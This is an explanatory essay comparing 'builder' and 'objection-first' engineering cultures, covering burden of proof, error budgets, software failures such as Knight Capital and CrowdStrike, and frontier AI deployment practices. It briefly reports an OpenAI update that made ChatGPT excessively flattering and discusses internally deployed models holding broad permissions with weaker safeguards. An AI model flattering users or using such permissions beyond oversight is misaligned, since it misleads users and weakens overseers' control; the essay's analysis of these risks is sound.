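# Builder Cultures and Objection-First Cultures in Engineering Dangerous Technologies

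## What it means to proceed with a safety objection unanswered

Engineers who work on dangerous technologies regularly have to decide what to do about a hazard nobody yet understands. Suppose a team plans to fire a new rocket engine tomorrow morning. This afternoon an engineer reports that a valve may stick when cold, which could burst a fuel line. A proper analysis would take three weeks, so nobody can confirm or rule out the fault before the test.

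Suppose an engineer warns that a valve might stick during a rocket engine test. One team clears the test stand, adds a pressure sensor that would reveal a stuck valve, and fires the engine, planning to design a better valve if this one sticks. That team has a **builder culture**, an engineering practice in which work goes ahead with safety objections open, and people find and fix failures through use. Another team cancels the firing and starts a three-week analysis, because its rules forbid a step until someone has resolved the known safety objections to a set standard. That team has an **objection-first culture**. In both cases, the **open objection** is a specific, stated reason to think that a design or activity could cause harm, which nobody has removed, bounded or formally accepted, so a general unease about rockets would not count.

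These are simplified types, and most real fields mix them. NASA's procedures do too. Under *NPR 7120.5*, the rulebook for NASA's space flight projects, a team member may agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a "formal dissent", which can go as high as the agency's Administrator. NASA also appoints Technical Authorities, senior specialists whose funding does not depend on the project they watch. Both provisions seem to reflect an objection-first approach, but the rules also allow work to continue before an objection is resolved. When a Technical Authority and a project manager are in formal dispute, they must reach a resolution before the work goes ahead only "whenever possible". A manager who thinks it best for the project may "proceed at risk" during the appeal, as long as the next level of management knows.

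### Four ways to close an objection

The team with the doubtful valve could remove the hazard by choosing a design without that valve. It could bound the hazard's probability by chilling and cycling a few hundred valves, or bound its harm by putting a blast wall between the engine and the crew. A named person with the authority to do so could accept the risk. Or a chief engineer could decide that the objection is mistaken or too weak to justify delaying the test, and overrule it.

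The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for managing hazards in weapons and other equipment, ranks the ways a program can deal with a hazard. The program should eliminate the hazard through design if it can. Otherwise it should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warning devices, and use signs, training and protective clothing as a last resort. The program scores each hazard by severity and probability. "Catastrophic" covers a possible death or a loss of $10 million or more, and "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. A hazard that is both catastrophic and improbable still carries a "medium" risk. The program can remove the hazard from the scale only by making the accident impossible, and training and warnings don't count towards that.

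Before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, an official of the right rank must sign to accept the remaining risk. For the more serious risks, a representative of the users must also concur. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so what counts as acceptable depends heavily on who that authority is. Acceptance creates a record of the hazard and makes a person answerable for it, but it does not reduce the hazard.

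Overruling an objection achieves less. It ends the procedure, but if the engineer was right about the valve, the valve will still stick, and nobody has taken responsibility for the risk. Disagreement can also continue after a risk is formally accepted. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a talk to engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, described this as "churn". Its most common form arises when a program has accepted a technical risk, strong disagreement persists, and nobody files the formal dissent that would force a resolution.

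### The burden of proof

Much of the argument between the two cultures concerns the **burden of proof**, the duty to supply evidence that meets a set standard. The party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The phrase packs together four questions that are easier to handle apart:

1. Who supplies the evidence?
2. To what standard, that is, how strong must the evidence be?
3. Who decides whether the evidence meets the standard?
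4. What happens if the evidence is inconclusive? The answer is the **default**: the work proceeds, or it stops.

Suppose an engineer warns that a valve might stick during tomorrow's engine test, and the evidence can't settle whether it will. A builder team runs the test unless the engineer can show that the valve will stick, while an objection-first team postpones it until the test director can show that it won't. Both teams have the same facts and are equally honest about them. If the evidence were clear, they would probably make the same decision, since few builders knowingly fire an engine that will explode, and an objection-first team has no reason to delay a sound one. The default matters when the evidence is inconclusive, and engineers working on a new technology soon reach questions that the evidence can't answer.

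An organisation's answers to the four questions can also differ from what its general attitude suggests. NASA encourages dissent and forbids retribution for it. But according to Hyde and colleagues, it expects dissenters to bring a well-supported argument based on data. An engineer with a sound worry but no data therefore starts at a disadvantage.

### A rule for the simplest case

How strong should the evidence be? Decision theory has an answer for a stripped-down version of the problem. Let a release bring benefit *B* if it turns out safe and loss *L* if it turns out unsafe, and let holding back bring nothing. Write *p* for the probability of harm. The expected value of release is then

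(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

This is greater than zero, and release is worthwhile, only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the benefit, release is worthwhile at any probability of harm below 10 percent. If the loss is 999,999 times the benefit, the probability must be below one in a million.

The same arithmetic underlies standards of proof elsewhere. Under Kaplan's formula, given in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a court should find against the defendant when the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Lawyers usually describe the standard in civil suits this way, although Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that a ratio between the two sides' accounts describes it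 better. Physicians reason similarly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where the doctor wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

The rule shows why people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the release. Someone who thinks the worst case is a recall and a bad quarter has a threshold of several percent or more, while someone who thinks it is a pandemic has a threshold close to zero and will consider the other's evidence irrelevant. Lower thresholds also require far more testing. About 29 independent trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a failure rate is below 10 percent, but showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. When the possible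 loss is very large, clean trials alone will therefore almost always be inconclusive, and the decision will depend on the default.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of *p* and *L*, which for rare disasters are often guesses. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, raises the possibility that a regulator will dramatically overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe and so hold back a useful technology. When *L* is large, a tenfold overestimate makes the threshold roughly ten times as strict. An underestimate loosens it by the same factor, and people discover the mistake when an accident happens.

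### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats release as a single yes-or-no choice based on the evidence in hand. Real projects can usually gather more evidence first, which can change the decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an AI model earns 100 points for a successful deployment, loses 150 for a failure after launch and gets nothing for halting. With those payoffs the threshold is 100/250, or 40 percent. At a 30 percent chance of failure the rule therefore favours deploying, for an expected gain of 25 points. But the model may also inspect the safety evidence first, which in most versions deducts between 0 and 60 points. Suppose that inspection would reveal for certain whether the deployment will fail. The model could then halt in the bad cases and expect 70 points, minus the deduction. If the deduction is less than 45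 points, inspecting first is better than deploying immediately, even though the release passes the rule.

Some evidence comes only from trying. This is the main reason builders give for not waiting, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a general defence of trial and error on it. But a trial need not be a full commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) presents an economic model of AI adoption in which a firm can deploy, wait, or run a pilot. A pilot costs a limited sum, teaches the firm about its own operations and leaves the larger decision open. The paper draws on the theory of real options, in which the right to decide later has value in itself. A firm that can wait should therefore generally demand more than a positive expected value before it makes an irreversible commitment, so its threshold should be stricter than *B*/(*B* + *L*). The theory also requires a pilot's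 downside to be bounded, which rules out any test that could itself cause the disaster, however small its budget.

Waiting is also risky if a hazardous system is already running. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which researchers study safety while existing systems stay in use. The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe if and only if it removes more later hazard than accumulates during the pause. In one scenario, a pause at the stage the paper labels "Automated Coder" cuts that probability from 75 percent to 15 percent, and starting later does no better. If stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated, a later pause can be slightly safer, with a 27 percent probability of catastrophe compared with 30 percent for the earlier one. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are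 not forecasts, but they show that the value of waiting depends on how quickly researchers learn and how long their findings remain useful.

Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives or bears them. If *L* is nine times *B*, and the developer collects the whole benefit but bears only a ninth of the loss, its private threshold is 50 percent, while the threshold for everyone together is 10 percent. Even an accurate sum would not establish that the people at risk consent. NASA requires the people who will bear a risk to human safety, or their spokespersons, to agree to it formally. This is workable for a crew of astronauts, but nobody can collect such consent from everyone an escaped virus might reach.

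### Two opposite defaults

Public policy has one doctrine for proceeding when a safety objection is unanswered and another for holding back. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States, to define the **precautionary principle**. Their statement, given in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. People who apply the principle must decide openly and democratically, involve anyone the activity may affect, and examine the alternatives, including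 doing nothing.

The opposite doctrine is **permissionless innovation**, which the policy analyst Adam Thierer set out in a book of that name and defined again in Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017). He defines it as the view that governments should generally permit experiments with new technologies unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm. He wants evidence of concrete potential harm, not worst-case hypotheticals, and he prefers fixing problems after they arise to imposing controls in advance.

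The precautionary principle and permissionless innovation disagree about who must supply the evidence, and both are vague about how much is needed. The Wingspread statement does not specify how much evidence would meet the proponent's burden, and the "compelling" case required by permissionless innovation could mean almost anything. Thierer acknowledges that the precautionary principle has many versions, that few defenders of permissionless innovation want to abolish regulators, and that neither side has an agreed definition of technological harm. Both doctrines also concern what governments should allow, whereas the two cultures are ways of doing engineering. A company that needs nobody's permission may still refuse to proceed until it has answered its own engineers' objections.

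### The steps in a frontier model's life

Applying this to AI requires knowing which step an objection would delay. A **frontier AI model** is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its developer pretrains it on a very large body of data, then post-trains it into an assistant, testing snapshots along the way. The next step is usually **internal deployment**, the use of the model inside the company, followed by release, which may happen in stages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanied the model in April 2026, describes this process for one model. Early signs in training suggested that the model was very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using an early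 version on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. Anthropic released a later model in two versions with identical weights but different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general access and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users.

A company that uses a model internally has already deployed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model inside the company often has fewer safeguards than the version customers use and broader permissions, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. It also helps build its successors, so internal use shapes what the company later releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno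 and colleagues, 2026) goes further and counts a model as internally deployed whenever it does such privileged work, even if the public can use it too. An objection that delays only the release therefore takes effect after the model has started this work.

OpenAI has handled objections differently at two of the earlier steps. In one case, it followed builder practice inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited use. In the other case, its default was to stop. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training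 by reward, until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment.

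## The case for building while objections remain open

Software is where the builder culture has its best record, mainly because mistakes there do little damage and are easy to fix. A web company can change its product for every customer in minutes and change it back almost as quickly. A bad line of code may lose it a few hundred page loads, whereas a car maker that fits a bad part faces a recall. If the web company held every change until someone had resolved every doubt about it, the delays would do more harm than most of the mistakes. Defenders of the practice usually go further and claim that building this way makes the product safer, because use exposes faults that nobody would have thought to raise as objections.

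### One change on its way to the customers

Suppose an engineer at an online shop has rewritten the code that calculates delivery charges. A colleague suspects the new code will fail for customers with two addresses on file. She can't prove it, and checking every combination would take weeks.

The engineer submits the code anyway, and a server runs several thousand automated tests on it within minutes. Many of those tests were written after something broke. If the code passes, the release system installs it on a few machines that serve about 1 percent of customers, which engineers call a canary release. Monitoring software compares error counts, page load times and completed orders for those customers with everyone else's. If the results for the 1 percent worsen by more than a set amount, the system reinstalls the old version without waiting for approval. Otherwise, the release expands over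 hours or days to 5 percent of customers, then 25 percent, then everyone.

When a change fails, the team writes up what happened and why the safeguards missed it. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes how Google runs its services, calls this a "blame-free postmortem culture". The method depends on people reporting their mistakes, and an engineer who expects punishment has a reason to hide them.

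The colleague's objection was still open when the release began, and the release settled it. If customers with two addresses can't check out, a few of them will hit the fault, the error count will rise, and the shop will be running its old code again within minutes.

But a canary detects some faults much better than others. If a fault affects a fraction *q* of requests, a trial of *n* requests will hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A trial of 10,000 requests is almost certain to reveal a fault that affects one request in a thousand, but has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing one that affects one in a million. A canary also can't reveal a fault that appears only at full scale, such as a database that fails when every customer uses the new code at once.

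### A budget for failure

Google decides how much failure to tolerate with an **error budget**. A team first sets a service level objective, a target for how much of the time its service must work. A target of 99.9 percent lets the service fail 0.1 percent of the time, which gives a budget of 43.2 minutes over 30 days. A target of 99.99 percent would leave 4.3 minutes. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that the target isn't 100 percent because each further gain in reliability costs far more than the last, and users notice it less.

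Staged release lets the team make more mistakes within the same budget. If a change breaks the shop completely for 1 percent of customers and the system withdraws it after ten minutes, the damage equals a tenth of a minute of total failure. The team could make that mistake 432 times a month without exceeding the budget. If it released the same change to everyone at once, the fifth such mistake would exceed it.

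Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Google Cloud (2018) noted that one very bad day could freeze releases for a month, which "may not be acceptable", and advised teams that could not accept this to at least slow releases drastically. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, the rule first requires everyone with a stake in the product to approve the target, and the organisation to commit in a written policy to using the error budget when it makes decisions.

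Under this arrangement, the number of minutes left determines who bears the burden of proof. While minutes remain, an engineer who objects to a change has to persuade the team, and if the evidence is inconclusive the change goes out. Once they run out, the burden falls on whoever wants the change. Teams don't have to argue over every release, which helps in organisations where developers want change and operators want stability.

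However, the budget counts only harm that has already happened and assumes that harms add up. A leak of every customer's card number might use only one minute of the budget and leave 42. O'Reilly's account recognises a limit of this kind when it names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to its claim that 100 percent is the wrong reliability target for basically everything.

### Answering an objection without accepting it

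The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, can reach agreement while some engineers still object. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) explains that the group must address every technical objection but does not have to accommodate them all. The IETF calls the result **rough consensus**.

The chair of a working group should ask whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it, because almost any design displeases somebody. The group may find an objection sound and change the design, or the objector may decide that it was a matter of taste. In the hard cases, everyone agrees that the flaw is real, but most of the group thinks that removing it isn't worthwhile. Resnick gives the example of a group that prefers a clumsy protocol to an elegant one because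 its members already have working code for something similar. The chair can then declare rough consensus over the objector's protest, but only after judging that the group has considered the issue and that the result still meets the technical requirements. The objector is owed a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

Resnick argues that rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, so a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to it, while five in favour and a hundred against might. If an objector gives up from exhaustion and tells the others to do what they want, the objection is still open. If two people agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, the group has two open objections instead of one. Under this rule, much of the "churn" at NASA described earlier, where disagreement persists but nobody files a dissent, would count as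 open objections.

Under rough consensus, the objector must give a technical reason and the group must answer it. If the chair finds the answer adequate, the work goes ahead even if the two sides still disagree. This is more demanding than ordinary builder practice, which lets a release begin with no answer. But the group only has to show that it considered the objection and had good reasons to proceed, which is much less than showing that the design is safe. That seems reasonable when the worst likely outcome is an awkward standard. RFC 7282 is informational and binds nobody, and Resnick wrote it partly because working groups had drifted towards counting votes.

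### Wildavsky's argument from unknown hazards

Neither error budgets nor rough consensus explain why leaving objections open should make people safer where failures injure or kill. Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain it in *Searching for Safety* (1988). His target was what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they can show that it will do no harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

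1. People can't foresee most of the hazards of a new technology.
2. Trials reveal those hazards, and small trials reveal them while the damage is still small.
3. The same technologies produce both danger and safety. A drug that injures some patients may save many more.
4. A rule that forbids risky trials therefore also forbids the safety that those trials would have produced.
5. This loss is nearly invisible. A regulator hears from patients whom a new drug has injured, but can't identify the people who would have lived if the drug had arrived sooner.

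Wildavsky concluded that a society which tries things and corrects its mistakes usually ends up safer than one which tries to prevent every mistake. He called the first strategy resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and the second anticipation. Resilience relies on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations, which help against dangers that nobody predicted. Money spent on preventing a particular danger does little good if a different one arrives. He preferred anticipation, however, where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

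Premises 3 to 5 are hard to dispute as general statements, but they don't establish how much safety any particular ban would forgo. Premise 2 is the weakest. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, argued that trial and error is appropriate only when there is good reason to expect that errors will be small and quick to recognise. Wildavsky discussed this objection and, by emphasising small trials, conceded part of it.

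The first premise also weakens the second. If nobody can foresee the hazards, nobody can promise that the first bad trial will be a small one. The argument therefore requires knowing at least an upper limit on the harm in advance. The online shop's engineers know such a limit because the canary reaches 1 percent of customers and the old code still works. A tester who doesn't know how far the damage could spread can't rely on Wildavsky's conclusion.

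### Whether speed costs stability

Software builders can work quickly without giving up reliability, according to DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that has surveyed the industry on this for more than a decade. DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses and measured both throughput (how often and how quickly changes reach users) and instability (how often changes fail or force unplanned repairs). Of the seven groups into which it sorted teams, two, with 40 percent of respondents, did well on both measures, while another 10 percent of respondents struggled with both.

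The survey shows only that a team can release often without failing more often. It doesn't show that frequent release causes stability, since a skilled team with good tests would probably be both fast and stable. Another 15 percent of respondents worked on teams that were stable but slow, so cautious teams can be reliable too.

Failures are still common. Only about 17 percent of respondents said that 4 percent or less of their changes fail, and about 38 percent said that more than 16 percent do. Recovery is also often slower than at the online shop. About a fifth usually recover within an hour and a little over half within a day, but some 15 percent need more than a week. Many organisations that release software the way builders do therefore lack the quick recovery that justifies the practice.

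AI-written code has made this more pressing. In DORA's 2024 research, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5 percent fall in throughput and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. By 2025, when 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, greater adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA found no evidence for a reply that builders might make, that extra failures matter less if AI also helps teams fix them faster. Instability harmed product performance and worsened burnout as much among heavy users of AI as among others. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) attributes the pattern to teams making more changes without strong tests and fast feedback. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that "stability kind of comes second", so he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first.

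These correlations come from self-reports, which can be badly wrong. DORA cites a study by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19 percent while they believed the tools had made them 20 percent more efficient. DORA's newest publication, *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), doesn't settle the matter. According to InfoQ (2026), it describes an "instability tax" and includes a sample calculation in which downtime costs an extra $344,000, but that figure is based on an assumed rise in failed changes from 5 to 6 percent.

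Machine records are more encouraging. The testing company CircleCI analysed more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that success rates on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low. Developers were also fixing breakages sooner, although most teams weren't shipping faster. CircleCI sells the tools it recommends, so some caution is in order, but the figures fit Harvey's expectation that stability follows later.

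The companies that cope best seem to strengthen their safeguards as they speed up. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response to a surge in code changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). charity.wtf's *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* describes the software company Fin, which tripled its merged changes per person in nine months while downtime fell by 35 percent. Fin's code quality had declined for 18 months before it began to improve.

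The same essay usefully suggests that when a team is arguing about whether to ship AI-written code that no person has read, the enthusiast should ask the sceptic what would make her comfortable shipping it. She might ask for better tests, or a first trial on something unimportant, which the team can then schedule. The essay also says that the engineers who will have to deal with the failures should help set the conditions. The team still aims to ship the code, but the objector has a say in the standard of proof.

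### Failures that were not small, visible or reversible

The method works when failures are small, somebody notices them quickly, and the team can undo them. Three well-known cases show how a company or project can lose one or more of these conditions without realising it.

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had one of the most expensive software failures on record, which the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed in a 2013 order. Over several days, a technician had installed new code on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but he missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When trading opened, the switch turned on the old function on the eighth server, which began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes,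 Knight made more than four million unintended trades while handling 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

Knight had installed the code in stages, so a staged release alone wasn't enough. Staff could in principle have seen the failure, since the system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The rollback then made matters worse, because engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to fail like the eighth. Even a perfect rollback would have left Knight owning the shares, because a completed trade is binding.

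On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike released new versions of its security program in stages, but it sent small data files describing new threats to all customers at once because speed matters against attackers. One of these files caused the program, which runs deep inside Windows, to read a twenty-first value where it had received only twenty, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

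The fault had been present for months. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, earlier files of the same type had worked because none of them made the program check the twenty-first value. Those successes looked like evidence of safety but had never tested the broken part. CrowdStrike learned from this failure of the builder's method and has begun releasing these data files in stages too, but the failure mostly harmed other people.

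The reasons for setting an objection aside can go out of date, as the emergency patches to PHP in October 2026 showed. PHP is a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites. In 2024 security researchers found several worrying bugs in it. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that they went unfixed because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, built attacks that could take over a web server. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug since 2024. Their judgement depended on what attackers could do at the time, and that changed as the tools improved. A team that overrules an objection for a reason like this needs to reconsider it when the reason no longer holds.

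The PHP maintainers planned to keep the flaws secret until they published the fixes on Thursday, October 22. Two days before, screenshots of the attack tool and of a deleted forum post began to circulate, and a security firm publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) says that the leak led PHP to release the fixes a day early, and that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that would have told people what to do. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) puts the leak one day before the planned disclosure. Somebody knew about the flaws before either date, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to October 17. It reports that mass activity began soon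 after the patches appeared.

A web company can roll back its own servers, but PHP's maintainers can only publish a fix and hope that others install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had been installed. Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026) records that patching still went ahead around the world, and by October 30 Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". That judgment may have been premature, since Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) had already reported a further flaw that would get no emergency patch, and on November 4 Ferreira described a new chain of exploits being used to attack servers. Patching after the fact worked fairly well here, under great pressure,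 but it doesn't remove intruders who are already inside a system.

### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI applies the builder's method to AI under the name **iterative deployment**. *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) explains the company's reasoning. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly, so it thought it sensible to prepare for that moment by treating each model with far more caution than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI says it did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator whose full version it held back for months for fear of misuse. It now sees progress as a series of increasingly useful systems, and reasons that if the next system resembles the present one, the way to make it safe is to learn from the present one in use. OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

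It gives two further reasons for releasing models as they improve: society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits. The argument has considerable merit. Hundreds of millions of users will try things that no test team would think of, and a company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. These conditions are close to those of the online shop.

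However, the argument holds only if each new model fails in similar ways and on a similar scale to the last, because otherwise the lessons don't carry over. CrowdStrike's earlier files show how a run of successes can leave the dangerous case untested. OpenAI partly allows for this. In the same document, it says that as the stakes rise, it may release some systems only to trusted users or in constrained settings, and may release things an AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

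Who bears the burden of proof at OpenAI depends on the danger. For ordinary faults, an objector must show a serious problem, and if the evidence is inconclusive, OpenAI releases the model and monitors it. For severe risks, the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reverses this. Before deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are good enough. Its decision to hold back its largest reinforcement learning run, described earlier, suggests that it is willing to apply the stricter default before release as well.

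### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case that is less tied to any company's interests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions adopted them slowly. They distinguish a model's capabilities from the power people give it. A very capable model does little damage unless somebody connects it to something important, and they expect firms, customers and regulators to resist making that connection until the model has proved reliable.

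This gives them an answer to the fear that an AI would pursue a badly specified goal to a disastrous end. They argue that such a system would fail in small ways long before anyone trusted it with important decisions, so in effect they expect society to carry out a staged release. For example, an AI that misunderstood instructions so badly would be no good at booking travel, so nobody would put it in charge of a power station.

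They base their policy on their doubts about prediction. Drawing on earlier work on the governance of new technologies, they compare two approaches that act before harm, risk analysis and precaution, with two that act after it, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution require knowledge of AI's dangers that nobody has before deployment, and liability works poorly when it is hard to trace what caused a harm. They therefore prefer resilience, in much the same sense as Wildavsky. They want incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger cyber defences and more technical expertise in government, all of which would be useful whether or not their forecast is right. They oppose **nonproliferation**, the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because it concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few systems that might all fail together.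 The CrowdStrike failure, in which one company's file stopped airlines and hospitals on the same day, is an example of the harm such dependence can cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who wants the government to restrict AI development must justify the restriction. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to do so. They place the burden of proof for using AI in dangerous settings on those who want to use it, who must show that it works there under the rules that already govern medicine, aviation and similar fields. Development can therefore continue when the evidence is inconclusive, but high-stakes use must wait.

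Narayanan and Kapoor's position is more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest, but it relies on somebody checking before AI gets real power. Knight Capital gave a forgotten piece of code direct access to the stock market without anyone deciding that it should have that access. An AI developer that lets a new model change the company's experiments and launch training runs is also giving the model power, and no customer or regulator has to approve the decision. The safeguard is strongest in hospitals and airlines, where regulators already demand evidence, and much weaker during internal deployment, which comes first.

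In a guide published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" technology they do not mean mundane or predictable technology. That November, they published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI progress running out of control within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about the likely pace of change, but they agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. They also agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience therefore depends on their forecast that this will not happen.

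## The case for resolving objections first

The certification of large passenger aircraft is probably the most successful objection-first system in engineering. Passengers can't inspect an airliner's wiring, and nobody can undo a faulty design change in flight. The manufacturer knows more about the design than anyone else and profits from selling it. The law therefore requires the manufacturer to show that the aircraft is safe enough before an airline carries passengers in it, and the aircraft stays out of service if the evidence is inconclusive.

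One argument for this arrangement is that faults are easiest to correct early. An engineer may be able to fix a weak latch on a drawing in an afternoon. If the same latch goes into 500 aircraft, it may kill people before anyone suspects it, and the airlines will have to replace all 500. Defenders can also answer Wildavsky's claim that people can't foresee most hazards. At the online shop, the objection arose only because a colleague happened to worry about customers with two addresses. An aircraft manufacturer has to search for objections whether or not anyone is worried, so it finds many faults that would otherwise come to light in an accident. And since every manufacturer must do the same work, a careful company is less likely to lose orders to a careless one.

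Aircraft certification rules let a manufacturer build and fly prototypes while objections are open, as long as the people on board are test crews who know the risk. The manufacturer must resolve the objections before the aircraft carries the public. Boeing first flew the 737 MAX in January 2016, 14 months before it was certified.

### How an airliner earns its certificate

Suppose a manufacturer designs an airliner with a new thrust reverser, the device that directs an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. If the reverser opened in flight, the aircraft could roll into a dive. In the United States, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the agency agree on which regulations apply, and the manufacturer must then show that the design complies with them.

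It starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list everything the aircraft and its systems do, and work out what would happen if each function failed or operated at the wrong time. They class each failure by its effects. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the subject, gives each class a maximum probability:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
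|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Possible injuries, significantly smaller margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The engineers class a reverser opening in flight as catastrophic. Its probability must therefore be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. With narrow exceptions, the ban on single failures applies however reliable the part is, so one lock wouldn't be enough even if the manufacturer calculated that it would break only once in ten billion hours.

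British regulators arrived at the figure of one in a billion while preparing to certify Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. They concluded that all such faults together should cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total. Both the tenth and the hundred were rough guesses. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed to meet both it and the ban on catastrophic single failures have proved acceptably safe in service.

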